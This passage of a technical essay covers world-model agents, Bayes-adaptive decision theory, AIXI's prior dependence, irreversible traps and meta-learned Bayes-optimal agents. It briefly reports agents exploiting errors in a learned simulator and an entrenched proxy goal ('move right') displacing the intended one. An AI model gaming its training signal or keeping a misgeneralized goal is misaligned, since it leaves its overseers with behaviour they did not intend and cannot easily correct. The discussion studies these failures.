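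Early successes can also fix the wrong goal in place. Suppose the agent earns a reward for reaching the exit, which is at the far right in 95% of levels. "Move right" is easy to learn and soon gains a lot of influence. A later rule, "go to the exit", is better, but it leads to different actions in only 5% of levels, so it has few chances to earn more reward than the older rule. Ruthenis argues that the older rule may never be replaced. A learning method that readily replaced good rules with slightly better ones would avoid the problem, but Ruthenis considers that unlikely without sophisticated oversight.

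An agent with an entrenched proxy goal would also judge its imaginary games by that proxy. If its internal goal was to move right, it would get better at moving right even in levels where the exit was elsewhere.

### Training inside a learned simulator

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, built an agent that practised on a learned model of its environment. One network compressed each video frame into a short code, another predicted the next code from the agent's actions and recent history, and a small controller chose the actions. In one experiment, based on the shooting game Doom, the controller had to dodge fireballs. The predictive network learned from 10,000 games of random play, then generated imaginary games for the controller to train in. In the real game, the best controller survived for 1,092 time steps on average, above the target of 750.

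Some controllers learned to exploit errors in the model. One found movements that stopped the imaginary monsters from firing. A controller trained with very little randomness in the imaginary game survived for an average of 2,086 of the possible 2,100 steps in that game, but only 193 in the real one, about as long as an agent acting at random. More randomness made the errors harder to exploit, but too much made the game too hard to learn.

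The controller doesn't plan ahead when it plays, but it does use the predictive network's running memory. Ha and Schmidhuber tested how much this memory helps in a car-racing game, where the controller trained on the real tracks. It scored 632 with only the encoding of the current frame and 906 when it also had the memory. An agent that doesn't plan can therefore still benefit greatly from a summary of its present situation.

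*World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes training in imagination as a way to move the computation for planning into training. The agent learns its responses from many imagined sequences, then acts quickly without searching through alternatives. Danijar Hafner's Dreamer agents follow this approach. The third version learned the video game Minecraft by playing it, and *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that the agent obtained diamonds in 0.4% of games after 100 million steps.

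Dreamer 4, the newest version that Hafner lists, never played the real game during training. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained a simulator on 2,541 hours of recorded human play and let the agent practise inside it. They tested the agent in 1,000 one-hour games, each in a randomly generated world. After learning to imitate the recorded players, but before practising, it made an iron pickaxe in 16.9% of games. Practice raised that rate to 29.0% and the rate for diamonds from zero to 0.7%. A similar imitator trained from scratch, without first learning to predict the game, made the pickaxe in 0.6% of games, so that learning helped even before practice.

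These results support the claim that an agent can practise on a model of typical environments. The policy improved in new worlds even though the imagined sequences started from recorded moments in other worlds. The results don't show that practice on a model is necessary. OpenAI's VPT agent obtained diamonds by imitating human players and then practising in the real game, though this took 194,000 hours of play.

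Dreamer 4 also differs in important ways from the network that Ruthenis imagines at this stage, which develops its own way to practise and uses it during play. The researchers wrote the algorithm that made Dreamer 4 practise, and it practised before the test. They also did part of the planning by giving it a fixed list of subgoals, starting with ten logs and ending with diamonds. Dreamer 4 shows that such practice could be useful, but gives no evidence that a network would start doing it unprompted.

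### Adding the present level to the model

Minecraft has the same rules in every world, so Dreamer 4 is a poor test of whether a prior stops being enough when the elements vary. Suppose a game has 20 kinds of element and each level contains five of them, giving 15,504 possible mixtures. A prior over these can be compact, for example "any five, with equal probability", but practising on them all is difficult. If the agent imagines 10,000 random levels, there is only about a 48% chance that any of them contains the current level's mixture. If it looks at the current level first and imagines only levels with those five elements, all 10,000 are relevant.

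Even with many possible combinations, random practice could still be enough if the rules it produces carry over from one mixture to another. Ruthenis's claim is therefore most convincing when elements interact strongly and the agent has limited time to practise.

Sometimes the agent needs to add just one number, such as the jump height, to a generic model. *Dreaming of Many Worlds* (2024) describes a version of Dreamer whose simulator receives the physical parameters of the current environment, such as a robot's mass. On two control tasks, this helped the resulting policies handle parameter values they hadn't been trained on. However, the researchers supplied the values, so the agent didn't have to discover them.

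Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Context and Diversity Matter*, studied how a predictive network can discover such facts from recent experience. It can recognise which of its training environments it is in, or it can learn directly how the present one behaves. Let $\mathcal{E}$ be the set of training environments, $e_0$ the present one and $T$ the number of steps seen so far. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their upper bounds on the prediction error are

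$$\text{recognition:}\quad \frac{|\mathcal{E}|-1}{\sqrt{T}} + \min_{e \in \mathcal{E}} \text{TV}(\hat{p}_e, p_{e_0}) \qquad\qquad \text{learning:}\quad \frac{\sqrt{|O|\,|S|\,|A|}}{\sqrt{T}}$$

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Recognition can do no better than the closest training environment, so some error may remain however much experience the network has. The first term of its bound also has a maximum, set by how much the training environments differ. Learning has no such remaining error, but it takes longer in environments with many possible observations $O$, states $S$ and actions $A$, and halving its bound takes four times as much experience.

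Wang and colleagues compared networks trained on 128 mazes and on 32,000 mazes, with the same total number of video frames. They scored predictions of the next frame using PSNR, where higher is better. In new mazes, the 128-maze network scored 17.5 after one step and 21.5 after 1,000, while the 32,000-maze network went from 16.4 to 24.7. The final difference of about three points means the 32,000-maze network had roughly half the squared error. In mazes from the training set, the 128-maze network was slightly better after 1,000 steps, at 25.7 against 24.7. Information about the particular maze improved prediction, but the experiment didn't test how well an agent would act on it.

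It is hard to say when such a network's model stops being generic and becomes situational. Only the network's memory changes as it explores, while its weights stay the same, so one could describe the whole system as a generic model that takes recent experience as an input. Researchers can still test the distinction by altering the memory, because a purely generic model would predict the same thing whatever the memory held. When Wang and colleagues shuffled 20% or 50% of the remembered observations, the 32,000-maze network's predictions worsened more than the 128-maze network's. A model is therefore more or less situational depending on how much its predictions rely on evidence from the present environment.

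A model can also be situational in one respect and generic in another. An agent in the platform game could know exactly where its character is and still assume a typical jump height.

Ruthenis's final stage uses a situational model to choose actions. *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) tests part of this idea with a network that generates an image of the expected result as it plans each action. The network trained on two-box versions of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, and then attempted four-box puzzles. It planned and carried out five actions at a time before seeing the real result. It solved 40% of the puzzles, while a network with the same starting point and task data that predicted only actions solved 2%. The first network imagined only one line of play, so its advantage didn't come from comparing plans.

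## What a prior alone can achieve and what updating adds

Practice on typical levels can prepare an agent well, but the agent still won't know which level comes next. Bayesian decision theory provides a way to measure how much better the agent would do if it knew, and how much of that improvement it can get by learning during play.

### Three players and two switches

Suppose a player has two switches and presses one of them in each of ten rounds. In environment A, the left switch gives one point and the right switch gives nothing. In environment B, the rewards are swapped. The environment is A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and it stays the same for the whole game.

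A prior-only player chooses its presses without using their results. The left switch earns 0.6 points per press on average and the right switch 0.4, so the best plan is to press left ten times, for an expected score of 6. An adaptive player also starts with left but moves to the right switch if left earns no points. It loses one point in B and none in A, so its expected score is 9.6. An informed player knows the environment from the start and scores 10.

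In general, the values of the three kinds of agent are

$$V_{\text{prior}} = \max_{\pi \in \Pi_0} \mathbb{E}_e[V^{\pi}(e)] \qquad V_{\text{Bayes}} = \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_e[V^{\pi}(e)] \qquad V_{\text{informed}} = \mathbb{E}_e\big[\max_{\pi} V^{\pi}(e)\big]$$

Here $\Pi_0$ is the set of prior-only policies, and the middle formula allows any policy that uses the history. In the last formula the maximum is inside the average, so the informed agent can use a different policy in each environment. The values never decrease from left to right, because an adaptive agent could ignore its evidence and an informed agent could ignore what it knows. The last two are equal if the prior puts all its probability on the true environment, as *Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014) points out.

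In the switch game, updating adds 3.6 points, and the adaptive player scores 0.4 less than a player who knows the environment from the start. With 100 rounds, the prior-only player would score 60, the adaptive player 99.6 and the informed player 100. The prior-only player's loss grows with every round, while the adaptive player's stays at 0.4 because one press identifies the environment.

These scores are averages over the prior. In B, the adaptive player scores 9, one point less than a player who happened to start with the right switch. Dimitrakakis (2011) stresses in *Robust Bayesian reinforcement learning through tight lower bounds* that a Bayes-optimal policy may not be the best policy for the true environment.

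### Learning from noisy results

A single press rarely reveals for certain which switch is correct. Suppose instead that the correct switch gives a point with probability 0.8, the wrong one does so with probability 0.2, and there are two rounds. If the prior probability that left is correct is 0.6, pressing left gives a point with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. A player who relies only on the prior therefore expects 1.12 points in total, while one who knows the correct switch expects 1.6.

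The adaptive player presses left first. If that scores a point, the probability of A rises to 0.48/0.56, or about 86%, and the player presses left again, with a 71% chance of another point. If the first press fails, the probability of A drops to 0.12/0.44, or about 27%, and the player switches to right, with a 64% chance of a point. The expected score is 0.68 points in the second round and 1.24 in total.

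Updating gains only 0.12 points here because the evidence is weak and the player has one round to use it. Over ten noisy rounds, the prior-only player scores 5.6, the adaptive player about 7.3 and the informed player 8.

A payment from the left switch and a failure of the right switch are equally strong evidence for A. Either one multiplies the odds on A by four, and the opposite results divide them by four. If $k$ is the number of results favouring A minus the number favouring B, the odds on A are $1.5 \times 4^k$:

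| Net evidence $k$ | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 9% | 27% | 60% | 86% | 96% |
| Better switch | right | right | left | left | left |

The same method works for larger problems. The agent plans over hyper-states, in which its belief is part of the state, so that a problem with unknown rules becomes a larger problem with known rules. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) credits Duff's 2002 work with this formulation, the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. For the switch game, let $b$ be the probability of A. The best expected score from round $t$ onwards is

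$$V_t(b) = \max_a \sum_{r} P(r \mid b, a)\,\big[\, r + V_{t+1}(b') \,\big]$$

where $r$ is the result of pressing switch $a$ and $b'$ is the belief after that result. After the last round there is nothing left to earn, so one can work out the last round for every possible belief, then the round before it, and so on back to the first.

The formula also determines when an agent should give up reward to gain information. Suppose a third switch always gives 0.9 points in either environment, and the other two work without noise again. The third switch is the best choice for a single round. But in a ten-round game it earns 9 points, while pressing left first and then using the correct switch earns 9.6. In a three-round game, the third switch is better, at 2.7 against 2.6. A Bayes-optimal agent doesn't give up reward for information that can't improve its later choices. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement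 Learning* (2023) makes this point about exploration in general. For example, an agent in a platform level with no ledges or gaps has no reason to test the jump height.

### A policy computed before play begins

The prior and the rules of each environment determine the best response to every possible history, so a designer could do this calculation before the game and fill in a table like Altair's. For two noisy rounds, the table has three rows: press left first, press left again if that earned points, and press right if it didn't. A player who followed the table would earn the full 1.24 points.

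"Relying on a prior" can therefore mean designing a policy from the prior alone or acting without using new observations. Here the designer uses only the prior, but the policy is still adaptive because the player's second press depends on the result of the first.

Even for this simple game, a full table would be large. Each round of the noisy game has four combinations of action and result, so there are $4^9 = 262{,}144$ possible histories before the tenth round. A player who follows the table from the start can reach only 512 of them, because the table fixes the player's actions, but that number still doubles with every extra round. However, the order of the results doesn't matter. After nine results, the net evidence has only ten possible values, the odd numbers from −9 to 9, so the player can replace the table with a counter and the rule "press left unless the count is negative".

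The counter is a situational model because it records what the player has learned about this particular game, and anyone who knows the prior can convert it into the probability of A. If someone fixed the counter at zero, the player would press left in every round and its expected score would fall from 7.3 to 5.6. Precomputing the policy has reduced the situational model to a small memory but hasn't removed it.

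This memory doesn't have to preserve the posterior. Just before the tenth round, the player only needs to know whether the count is negative. Earlier, it can merge counts that lead to the same choices whatever happens next. If it merges all such counts, it never needs to distinguish more than six cases. Training on many environments can produce similar memories in neural networks, and for some tasks there are proofs that an agent can't do well without such a memory.

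Few problems compress as neatly. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that the number of hyper-states grows exponentially with the number of steps the agent plans ahead, so solving large problems exactly is infeasible. This gives an agent a practical reason to update during play. In the switch game, an agent that updates has to process only the nine results it sees, not the histories that never occur.

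Dimitrakakis proposes a compromise in which the agent computes a policy without accounting for future evidence, follows it for a while, and then computes a new one from its updated belief. This agent adapts to what it observes, but it doesn't plan actions for the information they would provide.

Following the table and recalculating after each observation normally lead to the same actions, but they can differ when someone else reasons about the player's policy. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a game in which Alice draws a high or a low card and may show it to Bob. Bob then states how likely he thinks a high card is. Alice's loss rises with his estimate, from nothing if he is sure the card is low to 25 cents if he is undecided and a dollar if he is sure it is high.

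Once Alice has seen a low card, showing it costs her nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high, and she loses 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, she loses only 25 cents, so she does better with a policy that ignores what she observes. Updateless decision theory recommends following the policy that looked best before the observation, but Demski and Garrabrant point out that this works only if the earlier self could foresee every situation.

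### When a prior-only policy is enough

An agent doesn't need to adapt if one course of action is nearly optimal in every environment it might face. If a prior-only policy always scores within $\varepsilon$ points of the best possible score for the environment, neither an informed agent nor an adaptive one can beat it by more than $\varepsilon$ on average. If the third switch gave 0.97 points in both environments, pressing it ten times would score 9.7, more than the 9.6 from testing the left switch. The Bayes-optimal policy would then be prior-only, even though the player would never learn which environment it was in.

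A prior-only policy is also enough if the agent can't learn anything in time to use it. Suppose the noiseless switch game ends at the first wrong choice. Pressing left gives a 60% chance of 10 points and a 40% chance of nothing, so the best expected score is 6 for both prior-only and adaptive players. If left is correct, both players keep pressing it. If it is wrong, the game ends before the adaptive player can switch. An informed player still scores 10, so knowing the environment is worth 4 points, but a player can't gain them by updating during the game.

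Even when no mistake is fatal, evidence can also accumulate too slowly to be useful. Vanessa Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) gives the example of guessing a password. With 20 binary digits there are 1,048,576 possible passwords, and each failed guess rules out only one. An agent with time for 1,000 guesses has less than a 0.1% chance of finding the password, so it loses almost nothing by ignoring the results.

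Dimitrakakis proves a general result of this kind. Let $\varepsilon$ be the most that the agent's belief ever moves from where it started, measured by adding up the absolute changes in the probabilities of all the environments. If rewards are at most $r_{\max}$ per step and the discount factor is $\gamma$, a policy computed as if the belief would never change is within

$$\frac{r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\varepsilon$$

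of the Bayes-optimal score. With $r_{\max} = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the highest possible score is 10. If the belief never moves by more than 0.01, the agent loses at most 1 point. The condition is demanding, since a single result in the noisy switch game moves the belief by about 0.51. It is also only a sufficient condition. In the game that ends at the first mistake, beliefs change completely and updating still doesn't help.

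An agent that never updates must still consider the environments in its prior separately. Suppose a door opens on every attempt in 60% of levels and never opens in the rest. Averaging these rules gives an imaginary level where each attempt succeeds 60% of the time. In that level, ten attempts would almost certainly open the door at least once, but the true chance is still 60%. An agent that plans for the average environment can therefore choose a worse policy than one that scores each policy in every environment and averages the scores. In one of Dimitrakakis's experiments, an agent that planned for the average environment often got stuck in a poor routine, even though it kept updating the average.

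### How much depends on the prior

The theoretical extreme of a policy fixed by a prior is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 as a model of ideal intelligence. Its environment class contains every computable environment. AIXI predicts what it will observe, $x_{1:t}$, given its actions, $a_{1:t}$, by averaging over the whole class:

$$\xi(x_{1:t} \mid a_{1:t}) = \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}} w(e)\, P_e(x_{1:t} \mid a_{1:t})$$

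The agent then takes the actions with the highest expected reward under this mixture. A standard choice for the weight is $w(e) = 2^{-K(e)}$, where $K(e)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes environment $e$. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe than another gets about a thousandth of its weight.

AIXI updates constantly, but its prior determines its response to every history. It maximises expected reward under that prior, but *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that this doesn't mean it gets the highest reward in each environment. No computer can run AIXI, although a finite table could reproduce its actions for the first $k$ steps. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) use such a table to prove that computable policies can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's expected score. For example, if each reward counts for 1% less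 than the one before, the rewards after the first 459 steps contribute less than 1% of the maximum score. The proof shows that a suitable table exists, but gives no practical way to find it.

The length of a program depends on the programming language, or more formally on the choice of universal Turing machine. For prediction, this choice matters little, because changing the machine adds at most a constant to the number of mistakes. Leike and Hutter show that no such bound holds for an agent that acts.

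Their main example is a "dogmatic" prior, which can be built for any computable policy, however poor. It gives a large weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows that policy but gives zero reward forever if the agent deviates. As long as the agent follows the policy, this environment and the normal mixture make identical predictions, so no observation can reduce the agent's belief in this environment.

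Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and the prior favours the threat by ten to one, so the agent believes with probability 10/11 that deviating would bring zero reward forever. It therefore values deviating at no more than 1/11, or about 0.09. If it expects an average reward of just over 0.1 from the prescribed policy, it will follow that policy indefinitely, even if another action would give a reward of 1 every time. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, AIXI predicts only a third of the digits in a binary sequence correctly, while random guessing would get half right.

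AIXI learns to predict the results of its own policy accurately. But unlike a predictor, which sees the next observation whatever it believes, an agent sees only the consequences of the actions it takes, so it can hold a false belief about other actions forever.

Leike and Hutter also prove that if an agent cares about only a finite number of steps, every policy is uniquely optimal for some universal prior, at least on the histories it can produce. So an agent's Bayes-optimality is little evidence of its competence unless its prior is reasonable. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adds a prior that stops a computable version of AIXI from taking any action.

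These priors are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call the machines behind them unnatural. They would like a principled way to exclude such machines. One option is to require that a standard machine be able to simulate the chosen machine with a short program, but then we need a principled way to choose the standard machine.

More exploration can help an agent escape a bad prior. In Thompson sampling, the agent draws one environment at random from its posterior, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then draws again. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes this as a way to alleviate AIXI's failure to converge on optimal behaviour. In the noiseless switch game, a player using Thompson sampling starts with left 60% of the time and with right 40% of the time, which lowers its expected score only slightly, from 9.6 points to 9.52. But if the game ends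 at the first wrong choice, the expected score drops from 6 to 5.2.

### Irreversible mistakes

In Kosoy's sense, an agent learns an environment if its behaviour approaches the best possible for that environment. A class of environments is learnable if a single learning method can achieve this in every member. This standard compares the agent with one that already knows the environment, and good results in likely environments can't make up for failure in unlikely ones.

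The original noiseless switch game meets the standard. A player who starts with left has a regret of 0 in A and 1 in B, however long the game is, so its regret per round falls towards zero. The version that ends at the first mistake does not meet it. If the game lasts $n$ rounds and the player chooses left first with probability $q$, its expected regret is $n(1-q)$ in A and $nq$ in B. At least one of these is $n/2$ or more, so no agent can learn both environments, although each is learnable by itself. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an equivalent example and calls a state that causes such a permanent loss a trap.

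The class of all computable environments includes both, so AIXI can't satisfy this standard. It is still a good choice by the Bayesian standard, because a score of 6 is the best any agent can expect from the prior. Leike and Hutter note that Bayes-optimal agents approach the informed agent's performance in environments where every state keeps recurring whatever the agent does, provided they look further and further ahead. There, the agent always gets another chance to correct a mistaken belief.

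Most theorems about learning agents rule out traps in some way. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) reviews their assumptions. Some theorists assume that the agent can recover from any mistake or that someone periodically resets it. Others measure regret only from the situation the agent has reached, so a player who has just ended the game counts as performing perfectly from then on. A smaller group gives the agent enough prior knowledge to avoid traps.

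Kosoy's approach lets the agent hand some decisions to an advisor. The advisor must never enter a trap and must have at least a small chance of choosing an optimal action. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about both the environment and the advisor. At intervals, it draws a hypothesis from its posterior and adopts the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis it still considers plausible. If not, the action could be a trap, so the agent delegates the decision.

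In the switch game with a fatal mistake, the advisor would never press right in A or left in B. The agent can't be sure that either switch is safe, so it delegates to the advisor. If the advisor presses left, the agent can rule out B without having risked the fatal mistake itself, and can play the rest of the game correctly for a total of 10.

Kosoy proves that, in general, the average regret per step falls at least as fast as the fourth root of $1-\gamma$. Making the agent's effective time horizon 10,000 times longer cuts the bound on regret per step to a tenth and raises the bound on the number of delegations only tenfold.

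Plaut and colleagues extend the idea to environments with infinitely many states, where the agent never meets exactly the same situation twice. Their agent has no prior over environments. It asks a mentor for help when its situation is unlike those it has met, and otherwise relies on knowledge from similar states. They prove that both its regret per step relative to the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks for help fall to zero over time.

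Like other forms of matching by similarity, this method scales poorly with the number of dimensions in which situations vary. If that number is $n$, the bound on total regret grows with time $T$ as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. Halving the bound on regret per step requires running the method 16 times as long with one dimension and about four million times as long with ten.

A guarantee that an average falls to zero may also be too weak when mistakes are fatal. If the chance of catastrophe on each of $T$ steps is $1/\sqrt{T}$, that chance approaches zero as $T$ grows, but an agent that takes 10,000 steps would still expect 100 catastrophes if it could survive each one. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) therefore proves, under its assumptions, the stronger result that the total chance of catastrophe goes to zero.

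Whether a state counts as a trap depends partly on how one divides the prior into environments. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* shows that Bayes regret depends on this division, even though expected reward doesn't. For example, one could describe the fatal switch game as a single environment that contains a hidden, biased coin. An agent that knew this environment would still not know how the coin had landed, so it too could expect only 6 points. There would then be no regret and no trap, even though the player's options and expected reward would be the same.

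### When the true environment is outside the class

The discussion so far has assumed that the prior includes the true environment. Demski and Garrabrant call this assumption realizability and argue that it fails for any agent that is part of the world it acts in. Such an agent is smaller than its environment, so it can't hold even one exact model of it. Other agents make the problem worse. If Alice predicts Bob by simulating him while he simulates her, neither simulation finishes.

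The switch game shows what can go wrong. Suppose the player still has the prior from the noisy game, but left now gives a point in every odd round and right in every even round. The player presses left, receives a point and becomes 86% sure of A. It presses left again, receives nothing and returns to 60%. This cycle repeats for the whole game, so the player presses left every time and scores 5 out of 10, even though it updates correctly after every result. A prior-only player that alternated between the switches, starting with left, would score 10.

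Updating can also make the player confident in a false hypothesis. If each switch gives a reward half the time, the net evidence moves up and down at random. After 100 results, it is typically about eight steps from zero, which makes the player more than 99.99% sure of A or of B. If the game continues, the player will eventually become just as sure of the other one, and will keep changing its mind forever. Demski and Garrabrant list oscillation and miscalibration among the possible consequences of a prior that omits the true environment, along with bad estimates of averages and hidden causes.

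Bayesian prediction keeps one guarantee whatever the true environment is. Its total loss, in bits, exceeds that of any environment in the class by at most $\log_2(1/p)$, where $p$ is the prior probability of that environment. The excess over B, which has a prior of 0.4, is at most about 1.3 bits. But this is little help if every environment in the class predicts badly, and it doesn't guarantee good actions. The existing optimality results for AIXI's actions assume that the true environment is in the class.

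In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy discusses two ways to do without the assumption that the true environment is in the agent's hypothesis class. One is to prove regret bounds that allow a constant loss per step, proportional to the distance between the true environment and the nearest one in the class. The other, which Kosoy calls infra-Bayesianism, is to use hypotheses that describe only part of an environment and judge a policy by its worst result among the environments that fit the hypothesis.

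For example, a hypothesis might state that left pays with a probability of at least 0.7 in odd rounds and leave even rounds unspecified. This is true of the alternating game, and it guarantees that a player who presses left in odd rounds can expect at least 3.5 points over ten rounds. By 2023, Kosoy had analysed the regret of this approach for a class of bandit problems, in which actions don't change the state. Extending the results to reinforcement learning in general was still an open problem.

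## How training on many environments produces adaptation

The designer of the counter that plays the noisy switch game knew the prior and did the calculation in advance. A neural network can learn a similar strategy by playing many games. In memory-based meta-learning, researchers train a network with memory on environments drawn from some distribution, and the network learns to adapt to each one. They don't have to give it a prior, a list of hypotheses or Bayes' rule.

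### Bayes' rule in the training data

In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) explain why this works, starting with prediction. Suppose a network is trained to predict each result as someone repeatedly presses the left switch in the noisy game. For every training game, a computer draws environment A or B from the same prior as before. The network is given the results but is not told which environment the computer drew.

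In 1,000 such games, about 600 are A and 400 are B. The left switch pays 80% of the time in A and 20% in B, so the first press pays in about 560 games, 480 of them A and 80 of them B. The second press pays again in 400 of those 560 games, 384 of them A and 16 of them B. A payment therefore follows a payment 71% of the time. This matches Bayes' rule even though nobody has applied it, because few of the games that start with a payment are B games. By the same count, a payment follows a failure 36% of the time.

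The training algorithm penalises the network by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each actual result. If an event follows a certain history with frequency $q$, predicting it with probability $p$ gives an average penalty of $-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p)$, which is lowest when $p=q$. The network therefore minimises its average penalty by predicting 71% after a payment and 36% after a failure.

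At each step, the network combines the latest observation $x_{t-1}$ with its memory $m_{t-1}$ to produce a prediction $\pi_t$ and a new memory:

$$(\pi_t, m_t) = f_w(x_{t-1}, m_{t-1})$$

The weights $w$ encode what is common to the whole distribution, including how often A occurs. They stay fixed after training, so predictions can depend on earlier results only through the memory, which stores evidence about the current game. Every game starts with the same blank memory, so the first prediction, 56% here, depends only on the prior.

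Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with coins whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After $t$ tosses with $n_H$ heads, the best estimate of the probability that the next toss is heads is $(n_H+1)/(t+2)$, which is 60% after two heads and a tail. The order of the tosses doesn't matter, so the 1,024 possible sequences of ten tosses require only 11 memory states. The researchers trained a network with 20 memory cells on 100,000 sequences and plotted its memory as it processed new ones. The network's memory states formed almost the same lattice as the counts of heads and tails.

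The argument also applies to agents that act. If an agent is trained to maximise its score across many games, its objective is an estimate of $\mathbb{E}_e[V^{\pi}(e)]$, the average that a Bayes-optimal policy maximises. A network with memory can in principle reach that maximum, but without memory it can do no better than the best policy that ignores the past.

The result depends on what the training rewards. If the trainer instead teaches the network to imitate an expert who knows which switch is correct, the network learns Thompson sampling. After the left switch has given a point once, the expert presses left in 86% of games and right in 14%, so the network learns to choose randomly with those probabilities. It earns about 0.65 points on average on the next press, while a Bayes-optimal player, who always presses left at this point, earns 0.71.

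This assumes that the network is large enough, that training finds the best weights, and that the test games come from the training distribution. The training objective does not require the memory to be compact. Behaviour in games longer than those used in training depends on how well the network generalises.

### Comparing networks with the exact optimum

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested the theory on 14 tasks whose optimal solutions they could calculate. In ten of the tasks, the network predicted random outcomes, such as coin tosses or draws from a normal distribution with an unknown mean. In the other four, which were bandit tasks, it chose between two options with unknown average rewards. They trained ten networks on each task, in episodes of 20 steps that each began with a fresh draw of the unknown quantities.

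For the prediction tasks, Mikulik and colleagues gave the network and the exact Bayesian predictor the same observations and compared their probabilities. For the bandits, they compared rewards, because several policies can be optimal. The trained networks were almost indistinguishable from the optimum. In the examples they plotted, the match continued for 30 steps, ten more than in training.

Two systems can behave alike and still work differently, so Mikulik and colleagues also compared the internal states of the trained agent and the exact agent. They trained a separate network to translate the memory of one into that of the other, then checked how the second agent would behave starting from the translated state. For a bandit with all-or-nothing rewards, the exact agent stores the number of successes and failures on each switch.

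Translating the trained network's states into the exact agent's barely changed the outputs, but translating in the other direction often did. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks stored more information than they needed. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts but may leave a network in two different states, and the counts don't determine which one a translator should produce. The method may also have contributed, because it filled in only the few main dimensions of the network's memory and set the rest to their averages.

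In the bandit tasks, translating between the exact agent's memory and an untrained network's was often about as easy as it was with a trained network. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that a large random network maps each history to its own distinctive state, from which a translator can recover the counts. Finding the counts in a network's memory is therefore weak evidence that the network uses them, and comparing outputs is more informative.

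They also trained networks that had no lasting memory and saw only a window of recent steps. These networks performed much worse when the window was short. Extending it to the whole episode almost closed the gap in some tasks but not in others. So these agents did not need to be given a model, but they needed information about the current episode to do well, and the successful ones kept it in memory.

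*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo and Dabney, 2025) found that meta-trained agents can come close to the Bayes-optimal policy without a compact belief state. Agents with an added module for predicting their observations developed memories closer to Bayesian belief states. In difficult tasks that required the agent to seek out information, only the agents with this module learned the optimal policy.

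### Building in a belief about the environment

An agent can instead have a separate component for inferring its environment. *VARIBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) introduces an agent with three parts. An encoder maps the history to a probability distribution over $m$, a short list of numbers that represents the environment. A decoder uses $m$ to predict states and rewards, and a policy chooses actions from the current state and the distribution over $m$.

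The encoder and decoder train to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(m\mid h_t)}\big[\log p(\tau \mid m)\big] - \text{KL}\big(q(m\mid h_t)\,\|\,q(m\mid h_{t-1})\big)$$

Here $q(m \mid h_t)$ is the encoder's belief after history $h_t$, and $\tau$ is the whole sequence of states and rewards, including those after time $t$. The left-hand term is high when the belief predicts $\tau$ well. The KL divergence measures how far the belief has moved since the previous step, so the encoder is penalized for changing its belief without improving its predictions.

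Zintgraf and colleagues tested variBAD on a five-by-five grid with a hidden goal. A Bayes-optimal agent searches the possible cells systematically, then goes straight to the goal in later attempts. An agent using Thompson sampling picks a possible goal, walks there, and picks another, so it often crosses cells it has already searched. The Thompson sampling agent needed six attempts to match an agent that knew the goal, while variBAD needed three and the Bayes-optimal agent two. The decoder also showed variBAD's belief about where the goal was, because its predicted chance of a reward fell to zero for each cell the agent had visited without finding the goal.

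Without the decoder and its objective, variBAD reduces to RL², an earlier design in which a recurrent network receives its last action and reward and trains only on reward. In simulated walking and running tasks, both methods adapted within a single episode. RL² did worse on one task, where a robot had to discover whether to run forwards or backwards, and its training was slower and less stable. variBAD's explicit belief therefore made learning easier in these experiments but wasn't necessary for adaptation.

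VariBAD doesn't use the decoder after training, so it never runs its learned model forward to compare plans. The model helps shape the belief during training, and the policy responds to that belief directly. *Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer encoder-decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also takes the explicit approach, treating adaptation as updating an approximate posterior over tasks.

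### In-context reinforcement learning

The implicit approach has grown into a larger field called in-context reinforcement learning. *Reward Is Enough* (2025) traces it from two 2016 papers on recurrent networks to a 2023 paper by Laskin and colleagues, who gave the field its name. The agent is now often a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. It reads a record of its past actions and rewards, called the context, and adapts without changing its weights. According to *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the characteristic sign of this is that performance improves as the context accumulates information about the task.

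*In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) argues that such a policy does not need to represent a belief explicitly but must do some computation with the same effect. Two papers from October 2026 examine how closely this computation resembles Bayesian inference or reinforcement learning.

*Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) studies transformers that learn to predict the best action from a record of play. In theory, with unlimited data and a sufficiently expressive network, this training produces Thompson sampling, for the same reason that imitating the expert does in the switch game. The paper derives two conditions that any Thompson sampler must satisfy and tests them on bandit problems.

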